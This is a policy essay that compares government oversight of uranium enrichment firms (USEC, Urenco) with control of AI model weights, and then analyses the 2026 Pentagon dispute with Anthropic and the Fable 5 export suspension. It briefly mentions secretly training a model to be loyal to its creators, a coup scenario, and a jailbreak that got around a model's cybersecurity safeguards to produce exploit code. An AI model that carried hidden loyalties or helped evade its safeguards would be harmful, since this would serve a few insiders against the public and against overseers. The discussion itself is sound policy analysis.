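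The Genesis Mission is the most serious American attempt to build large-scale public computing for AI. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into one system for AI research. At the rate used above, the Solstice supercomputer could complete 10²⁶ calculations in under two weeks. But the department is building it with the companies that sell the chips and cloud services, so the department will depend on suppliers it might later want to restrain.

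Europe's plan is also part public and part private. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to build four or five gigafactories with private investors, who will want paying users. Britain's machines are more clearly public, and the government has promised to expand its research computing twentyfold by 2030. Today, Isambard-AI, one of those machines, would need about a year and a half to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

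SB 53, the 2025 California act that regulates frontier developers, also created CalCompute. Under the act, a consortium is to plan a public cloud and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but lawmakers would still have to pay for the machines.

Even Isambard-AI could run enough copies of a model for a great deal of independent testing, but neither it nor the larger plans could replace the companies' data centres. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smugglers had brought more than twice Solstice's planned capacity into China by the end of 2025. For the next few years, a government that wants to control compute will have to do so mainly through rules for private sellers, even if it also takes a share in the developers who buy from them.

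## What nuclear fuel companies show about profit and non-proliferation

Uranium enrichment is an earlier case of governments supervising companies that sell a dangerous technology. An enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and state monopolies, private firms and mixed companies have all run such plants. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Reaching reactor strength takes roughly three-quarters of the work of reaching weapons grade, so a country that can make its own fuel needs relatively little further enrichment to make material for a bomb.

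### The American monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all the country's bomb material and of the plants that made it. It kept the technology secret, even from Britain, America's wartime partner. In 1954 a new act let private companies build and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel inside them. From 1964 companies could own the fuel, and a few years later utilities began paying the government to enrich uranium they owned.

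Congress thus opened the less dangerous parts of the business first and kept enrichment under government ownership for half a century. The government's plants in Ohio and Kentucky made bomb material in the 1950s and switched to reactor fuel in the 1960s, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). In 1992 Congress created a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), to run the plants at a profit and prepare for a sale to investors.

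USEC soon took on a second job, buying uranium from Russia. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years, enough for more than 20,000 weapons. Russia would dilute it to the level used in reactors, and USEC, as the government's agent, would buy the fuel and resell it to power companies. Russia expected about $12 billion. In July 1998 the government sold USEC for nearly $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office. USEC, now owned by shareholders, remained the government's agent.

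### Why more Russian fuel could hurt USEC

The industry prices enrichment in separative work units (SWUs), which measure the effort needed to concentrate uranium-235. James Timbie, a State Department official, explains in *Energy from Bombs* (2004) that under the purchase, 30 tonnes of warhead uranium a year became 915 tonnes of fuel containing about 5.5 million SWUs. That was nearly half of what USEC sold, so its own plants had to produce less.

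Richard Miller, an analyst for the plant workers' union, gave the House committee the figures below. His union wanted the plants to stay open, but the prices broadly agree with those in other accounts.

| Price or cost, around 2000 | Dollars per SWU |
|---|---|
| USEC's old contracts with power companies | Up to 125 |
| USEC's average selling price | About 110 |
| Average cost at USEC's own plants | 97 |
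| Russian fuel, including shipping | 88 |
| New contracts with power companies | 80 to 85 |
| Making one more SWU at USEC's plants, outside summer | About 60 |

The plants had high fixed costs. If F is the yearly fixed cost and Q the number of SWUs produced, the average cost is

60 + F/Q

Before the Russian purchase, the plants made 13.6 million SWUs a year. At the 1995 average cost of $78.50 per SWU, that implies fixed costs of about $252 million. Miller said that Russian fuel had displaced 47% of production, which left about 7.2 million SWUs to cover the same fixed costs. The formula then gives an average cost of $95 per SWU, close to the $97 he reported for 2000.

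USEC could still profit by buying Russian fuel at $88 and selling it at $110, but it could have earned more by making the fuel itself. In the eight months of the year when electricity was cheap, USEC could have replaced about 3.7 million Russian SWUs and saved $28 on each, or about $103 million a year. USEC's own estimate was $100 million. As the old contracts expired, USEC would also be selling Russian fuel for less than it had paid.

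Faster purchases would therefore have removed bomb material from Russia sooner but cost USEC money. Thomas Neff, the physicist who first proposed the purchase, estimated in Arms Control Today's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* (1998) that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the purchase collapsed.

### Stiglitz's objection

The economist Joseph Stiglitz opposed the sale of USEC while he chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. He told the House committee in April 2000 that a private USEC would not want to import as much Russian uranium as national security required. He doubted that regulation or the threat of appointing other importers would correct this. He also saw little to gain from the sale, because USEC had few competitors to keep it efficient and he thought the new laser technology it promised had limited prospects. USEC abandoned that technology less than a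 year after the sale.

The best evidence for Stiglitz's view of USEC's incentives comes from 1996, when the state still owned the company. Russia offered to raise its 1997 deliveries of warhead uranium from 10 tonnes to 18. According to Arms Control Today, USEC replied that it could take only 12, then asked US officials to approve that figure without telling them about the larger offer. Stiglitz testified that USEC paid Russia "what can only be interpreted as hush money" to keep the arrangement secret. He said USEC's representatives then assured officials that the company would never slow the imports, unaware that some people in the room already knew about the deal.

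In November 1996 the government directed USEC to sign a five-year agreement on prices and quantities, which included the full 18 tonnes for 1997. The episode supports Stiglitz's worry about profit but weakens his case for keeping USEC in public ownership. USEC was state-owned, but Congress had told it to make money, and it put its plants ahead of removing bomb material from Russia.

### What USEC and its defenders answered

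In *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* (2001), Philip Sewell argued that USEC's interests were aligned with the government's. Sewell was USEC's senior vice president, and had negotiated the Russian purchase contract for the Energy Department a few months before he joined the company. He pointed out that private companies build submarines and stealth aircraft for the state, and that USEC sought official approval for every important step in the purchase. By the time he wrote, USEC had bought fuel made from 118 tonnes of warhead uranium, ahead of the original schedule. He blamed Russia for four interruptions in supply.

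GAO's findings partly support him. It reported that USEC had paid Russia consistently and accepted shipments on time, and that officials were satisfied with its performance. Three of the five delays GAO counted happened because Russia could not sell the natural uranium it received in exchange for its fuel. A lawsuit against Russia caused another, and defective shipping cylinders contributed to the fifth.

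But USEC also used its position to ask for money. In 1999 it considered resigning as agent unless the government paid it $200 million over two years, to compensate for profits that had fallen short of expectations. Its chief executive, William Timbers, told the House committee in April 2000 that Russian fuel cost more than USEC's selling price. This was true of new contracts, but GAO found that USEC still made money on the fuel overall because its older contracts set higher prices. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson refused the request, saying that the company might not need any money.

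USEC stayed on as agent anyway, explaining that losing the role would cost its shareholders more in the long run. By then it depended on Russian fuel for more than half of its sales. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, likewise argued that USEC needed, for its own sake, to perform well and remain the agent. This was a better defence than saying that profit and non-proliferation had always been aligned. As USEC's own plants became less competitive, it had more reason to keep the Russian fuel coming.

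### What it cost the government to keep the purchase going

In 1998, the greatest threat to the purchase came from the government's efforts to make USEC more valuable. Before the government sold USEC, the Energy Department transferred about 73 million pounds of natural uranium to the company. Three Western firms had just agreed to buy the natural uranium that Russia received in exchange for its fuel. When they learned how much USEC planned to sell, they expected prices to fall and withdrew.

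Russia was therefore being paid for only about two-thirds of its fuel's value. In September, President Boris Yeltsin told Clinton he intended to announce the end of the deal, but Clinton talked him out of it. Congress then provided $325 million to buy uranium left over from two years of deliveries. In March 1999, the two governments and the Western firms reached a new agreement, under which the Energy Department would also keep some of its own uranium off the market for ten years.

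The government intervened again in 2000, when USEC decided to close its Ohio plant. The Energy Department planned to spend $630 million, partly on keeping the plant ready to restart if Russian deliveries failed. That sum and the $325 million add up to about half of what the government earned from selling USEC. Some of the $630 million was for other work, so the total overstates the cost of the purchase, but the government clearly gained less from the sale than the sale price.

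Officials later found a cheaper way to influence the company. In 2002 USEC needed government approval for a new pricing agreement with Russia. According to Timbie, the government withheld approval until USEC promised to build a modern enrichment plant and maintain production in Kentucky, then approved the prices the day after USEC signed.

The purchase ended on schedule in 2013, after all 500 tonnes had been converted, according to an interview with Fletcher Newton (Columbia Climate School, 2026). USEC stopped enriching uranium in Kentucky that year without having opened the commercial plant it had promised. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged as Centrus Energy. Stiglitz was right that the company would put its shareholders first, but the purchase was still completed. Nobody can say whether a public agency without plants to protect would have bought the uranium faster.

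### Urenco and its three governments

USEC's decline left Urenco, a European company with a plant in New Mexico, as the only commercial producer of enriched uranium in the United States. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco through the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and German power companies own the rest. According to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*, E.ON and RWE each hold half of the German share.

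Under the treaty, shareholders and the board run the business, while a Joint Committee of the three governments oversees non-proliferation. The committee deals with security classification, exports, technology transfers and safeguards against military use. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so any of them can block a transfer. According to Urenco, later treaties applied the same conditions to its technology in the United States and France.

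This arrangement gives a government power over dangerous exports whether or not it owns shares. Germany has the same vote as Britain and the Netherlands even though private companies hold the German third. Britain announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its stake but never sold it. A sale would have ended Britain's dividends but left its veto in place. American officials, by contrast, had to influence USEC through contracts, approvals and public money.

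The committee did not prevent the worst known theft of enrichment technology, by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. In 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked on centrifuges for Urenco's Dutch partner. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at the Almelo site helping to translate secret German designs, although he had clearance only for less sensitive work. A colleague, Frits Veerman, told his superiors that he suspected Khan and later lost his job.

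Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time, later said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

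The designs leaked through a private contractor, but there is little sign that it let this happen to save money or win business. The more obvious failures were giving an employee access beyond his clearance and not acting on a warning about him. State ownership would not have corrected either mistake, and three governments were already supervising the technology. Model weights could leak in the same way if a developer guarded its own servers well but gave a contractor access without similar checks.

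### Which duties held

The two companies' duties had very different results, depending on how precise they were and who could enforce them.

| Duty | Where it was written | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy set amounts of Russian fuel | Contracts and a 1997 memorandum | The State and Energy departments, which could replace USEC | Completed in 2013, after delays and public payments |
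| Keep both US plants open until 2005 | USEC's 1998 agreement with the Treasury | The Treasury, with exceptions | USEC announced one closure in 2000 |
| Prepare procedures for replacing USEC | A 1998 executive order | The White House | None existed when USEC threatened to resign |
| Control Urenco's technology and exports | The Treaty of Almelo | Each of the three governments | Governments kept their veto, but Khan stole designs |

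The promise to keep the plants open failed because of a poorly chosen exception, which let USEC close a plant if its credit rating fell below investment grade. In February 2000, despite weak profits, USEC announced that it would borrow and spend heavily to buy back its shares. The rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded it the next day. Miller accused USEC of arranging its own release from the promise. The company's finances were already deteriorating, so it might have lost the rating without the buyback. But a company should not be able to release itself from a public duty by making its finances worse.

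An escape clause like this would be especially risky in rules for AI developers. If a developer could drop its security obligations when they became unaffordable, its weights would be least protected when it was most tempted to sell them. A safer rule would transfer the weights to another custodian or stop their use until the developer could pay for security again.

The government's power to replace USEC was also mostly formal. The 1997 memorandum let the government bring in other agents and required USEC to keep buying for one or two years after it resigned. Timbie considers this an adequate safeguard, but in 2000 GAO found no contingency plan. The responsible committee kept no minutes, and an Energy Department official complained that it lacked information from USEC. Officials interviewed possible successors when USEC threatened to leave, but USEC would have had much less power to demand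 $200 million if a replacement had been ready.

USEC's written duties also failed to cover one way it could harm the purchase. It had to buy Russian fuel, but it could sell its own natural uranium in competition with Russia's. Its revenue from those sales rose from $25.9 million in the 1997 fiscal year to $101.6 million in 2000, even as prices fell. The sales could make the arrangement less attractive to Russia without breaching the purchase contract. Similarly, an AI company could guard its weights as required but sell access to a customer who used the model's answers to copy its abilities.

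In these cases, supervision therefore mattered more than ownership, but only when officials knew what the company was doing and could withhold something it wanted. USEC hid an offer from the government while it was state-owned, and completed the purchase under private ownership. Ownership still mattered in one respect, because once USEC had shareholders, the government could no longer simply order it to accept a lower profit and had to bargain or pay.

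### Where model weights differ from uranium

The United States could pay for 500 tonnes of Russian uranium and know that that particular material would not go into a Russian bomb, because it had left Russia. But a government that bought a dangerous model's weights would have to trust the seller to delete every other copy, including any on employees' machines or with contractors.

Inspectors can also measure uranium. American instruments on the pipes in Russian plants used radiation to check how enriched the gas was and how much flowed through. The Americans could not watch Russia dismantle the warheads and had to infer that step, but they could compare the uranium entering the dilution process with what came out. Copying model weights leaves no similar material to measure, and the IAEA-like agency that Belfield proposes would check companies and data centres instead.

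Khan's theft is a closer match for the theft of weights, because he copied information and left the originals behind. But Pakistan then needed years, special metals and thousands of precisely made machines, with many parts bought from foreign companies. This gave governments time to discover the effort and block some of the purchases. Someone who steals a trained model needs chips, which sellers such as Nvidia may be able to withhold, but a thief who already has them could run the model within days.

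## Whether government control puts too much power in one place

Governments can misuse dangerous technology as well as guard it. The uranium treaties and contracts relied on them as the trustworthy side, to stop companies from selling or losing dangerous material. If one state held all the strongest AI models, its leaders could use them against foreign rivals, against their own citizens or to escape the laws that limit their power, and no outside holder could refuse.

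Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. East Germany's secret police relied on tens of thousands of officers, and a coup fails if soldiers don't take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the loyalty would spread to every ministry or army that adopted the model. Or a few insiders could keep the models best at hacking, strategy and weapons design for themselves while everyone else used weaker ones.

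A company's leaders could do much of this too, and they are better placed to secretly train a model to be loyal to them because the engineers work for them. They also face fewer formal checks than a president, who has to deal with courts, elections and a legislature. At Anthropic, the co-founders control most shareholder votes, and the trustees who elect most of the directors cannot dismiss the chief executive. But a company has no soldiers or police, so its leaders would need officials to adopt the compromised model or join the plot. Public ownership would not remove the danger, because it would put the engineers and the soldiers under the same leaders.

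### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A merger would end the race among Western developers, but it might alarm China and speed up the race between countries. A single project might be easier to guard, but spies would concentrate on it. A government can also help several companies with security without merging them.

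The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no domestic competitor, and whoever controlled it could decide who else got advanced AI and on what terms. Forethought tentatively opposes centralisation mainly for this reason, but thinks making either arrangement safer matters more than promoting one. Its objection applies to full nationalisation and to Belfield's allied partnership, which would eventually absorb its competitors, but hardly to a public developer that works alongside private ones.

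### What Anthropic would not allow

In early 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the U.S. government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions named Claude Gov. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets themselves.

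In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. It was also concerned that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully collect scattered records that only a model could combine into a profile of every citizen.

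On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

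The government's best argument, made by Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to Trump, is that the people most accountable to voters should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. No commander would want to depend on reaching a supplier for permission. Michael also asked on CNBC who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

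These are good reasons to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help the Department switch. They don't justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its payroll.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the courts could reach opposite results on the same facts.

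| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Department, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Reason the court found for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
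| Effect | Permanent injunction against the wider ban | The Department can remove Claude and keep it out of defence contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied largely on the government's records. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government produced no evidence that this was possible and later cited instead the risk that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Dario Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

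The appeals court in Washington accepted a different argument, that the Department could reasonably fear a future version of Claude would refuse work the Department considered necessary, because Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority acknowledged that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

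The majority is right that a buyer may reject a tool that might refuse to work. But its interpretation of the law seems too broad, because most software suppliers limit how customers can use their products. Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

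The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Michael said the same day that the Department was not using Claude for "war activities". Civilian agencies can still buy Claude.

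Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its defence contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. This supports Judge Lin's finding of retaliation, though the two companies' terms may differ in important ways. Amodei had dismissed an earlier OpenAI arrangement with the Department as "safety theater".

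### If the state had held the weights

The Department already had much of the control that ownership would give it. Claude Gov ran on systems that Anthropic could not access, and the company could not read the Department's requests, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic might therefore never have known if officials had used Claude to spy on Americans. The limits on the Department's use were purely contractual, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted.

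Anthropic could still refuse to supply the next model, decide how to train Claude, complain in public and sue. A state that owned the weights and employed the engineers could have trained the restrictions out of the model. It would have had no contract to negotiate, so no company could have publicly refused or challenged the decision in court. Engineers could still have resigned or told Congress, but the government could have classified the dispute and prosecuted anyone who leaked it.

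State ownership would also have spared the military from replacing a working system and unrelated businesses from being threatened with a ban. But the public would probably not have learned that officials wanted to remove the limits. Private custody did more to expose the disagreement in this dispute than to prevent misuse.

### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

The Commerce Department's export order took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, and The Geek's Russian report *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably tell which of them were the foreign nationals the order covered.

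The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify certain software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

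The order relied on export control law. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which probably explains how the order could cover Anthropic's own employees. Applying this rule to a hosted model stretches it, because users receive the model's answers and never its weights. The Commerce Department had long advised that renting out chips was not an export for much the same reason. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode did not settle whether this use of the law is sound.

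Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic added a filter that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of tests. The Geek, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic also agreed to cooperate with the government on releasing new models and to report malicious activity. Officials thus used an order about one flaw to gain influence over later releases. That influence may be useful, but Congress had not voted for it, and Anthropic was bargaining with a government that could keep its best model offline.

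The order also affected people who could not vote in American elections. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that customers in Britain had lost access and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to AM.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

### One government in four roles

The US government buys AI models, regulates them and tests them, and it has discussed owning shares in the companies that make them. Each of these roles gives officials a reason to misuse the powers they have in another.

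| Role | What officials want | How another role can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Capable models with few restrictions | A regulator can punish a supplier that refuses its terms |
| Regulator | Safe releases and obedience to the rules | Agencies that need a model may oppose a delay |
| Evaluator | Accurate knowledge of dangerous abilities | An agency may value the same abilities for its own operations |
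| Shareholder | A higher share price and dividends | Fines, delays and bad test results reduce both |

The National Security Agency already has two of these roles. News reports in April said it had begun using Mythos, and its director chooses which models qualify for the classified review. The agency protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want a model that finds unknown flaws and may be slow to tell software makers about them. A separate evaluator could ask the agency for classified advice and make the final decision itself.

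The government's treatment of Anthropic was also inconsistent. While the Pentagon was defending its designation in court, other officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. Judge Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. A more charitable explanation is that the agencies had different needs. Even so, a company that deals with all of them may reasonably worry that if it refuses one, it will lose the others too.

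A public shareholding would complicate this further by giving officials a financial reason to keep warnings quiet, whether or not they were justified. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, then traded at about $87.63 before the market opened on 20 November, the day of Michael's CNBC interview. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. At that ratio, a 5% Treasury stake would have lost about $8.6 billion overnight. The slide had begun before Michael spoke, so he probably didn't cause most of it, but Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon still complained about the interview's timing.

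### Who could still refuse

Separate agencies would reduce these conflicts but would do little to restrain a president. Within days of Trump's February post, the Treasury, the State Department and others had stopped using Claude. Even the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created as independent bodies, followed his instruction. An AI evaluator would need a protected budget and a director whom the president could not dismiss at will.

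Courts did better in one case, when Judge Lin put the Pentagon's measures on hold 17 days after Anthropic sued. But at that speed, a suit over the suspension of Fable 5 would have won relief only at about the time the suspension ended. In April, the Washington court declined to block the other designation because it did not want to manage military suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts can also act only when someone sues, and citizens under secret surveillance usually cannot prove it, so judges would be less useful if the state owned the model.

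Congress can demand secret documents and withhold money, but it has to use those powers. The law Hegseth relied on in California required him to notify congressional committees. He did, but his letters did not describe any less drastic measures he had considered, although the law allows a designation only when none is reasonably available. Notice alone therefore achieved little, but Congress could also require a public explanation, with a secret annex, within a fixed time, and have the designation end automatically if none arrived.

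Published rules for military use would have helped most in this dispute. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause protects citizens only as well as the law does. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance of Americans with AI and set strict conditions on autonomous weapons, Anthropic could accept the clause and the Pentagon would not have to accept a private company's veto. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. The rules would also have to require records of how agencies use the models, and inspectors with clearance to read them, because the developers cannot see what happens on military systems.

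Having several developers is less effective at stopping misuse than it seems, because the government needs only one of them to agree. If each independently refused an unlawful request 80% of the time, five developers would all refuse only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Hegseth made the same point when he told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors. In practice, refusals are not independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that one company's stand may encourage others. Harshly punishing that company may instead frighten them.

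Having several developers protects better against a monopoly. If newspapers, opposition parties and state governments can use models almost as good as the president's, they can expose propaganda and defend their own systems. This is Forethought's strongest reason to keep more than one project, and the benefit would remain even if every developer sold to the military.

Giving foreign partners a vote would make it harder for one country to dominate the others. Each of Urenco's three governments can block a transfer of technology. With a similar veto over withdrawing a shared model, Britain could have stopped Washington from cutting off British users in June. For emergencies, the partners would need to let any one government order a short suspension, which could be renewed only if all of them agreed.

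Foreign partners would do less to protect Americans from their own government. Britain might not risk its intelligence relationship with the United States over domestic surveillance there, and American officials could copy the weights once the partners had unlocked them. A foreign vote would therefore have to supplement domestic law. That law should be in force before the state takes custody of the weights, because officials who already have the weights and the staff can keep using the model while Congress debates the rules.
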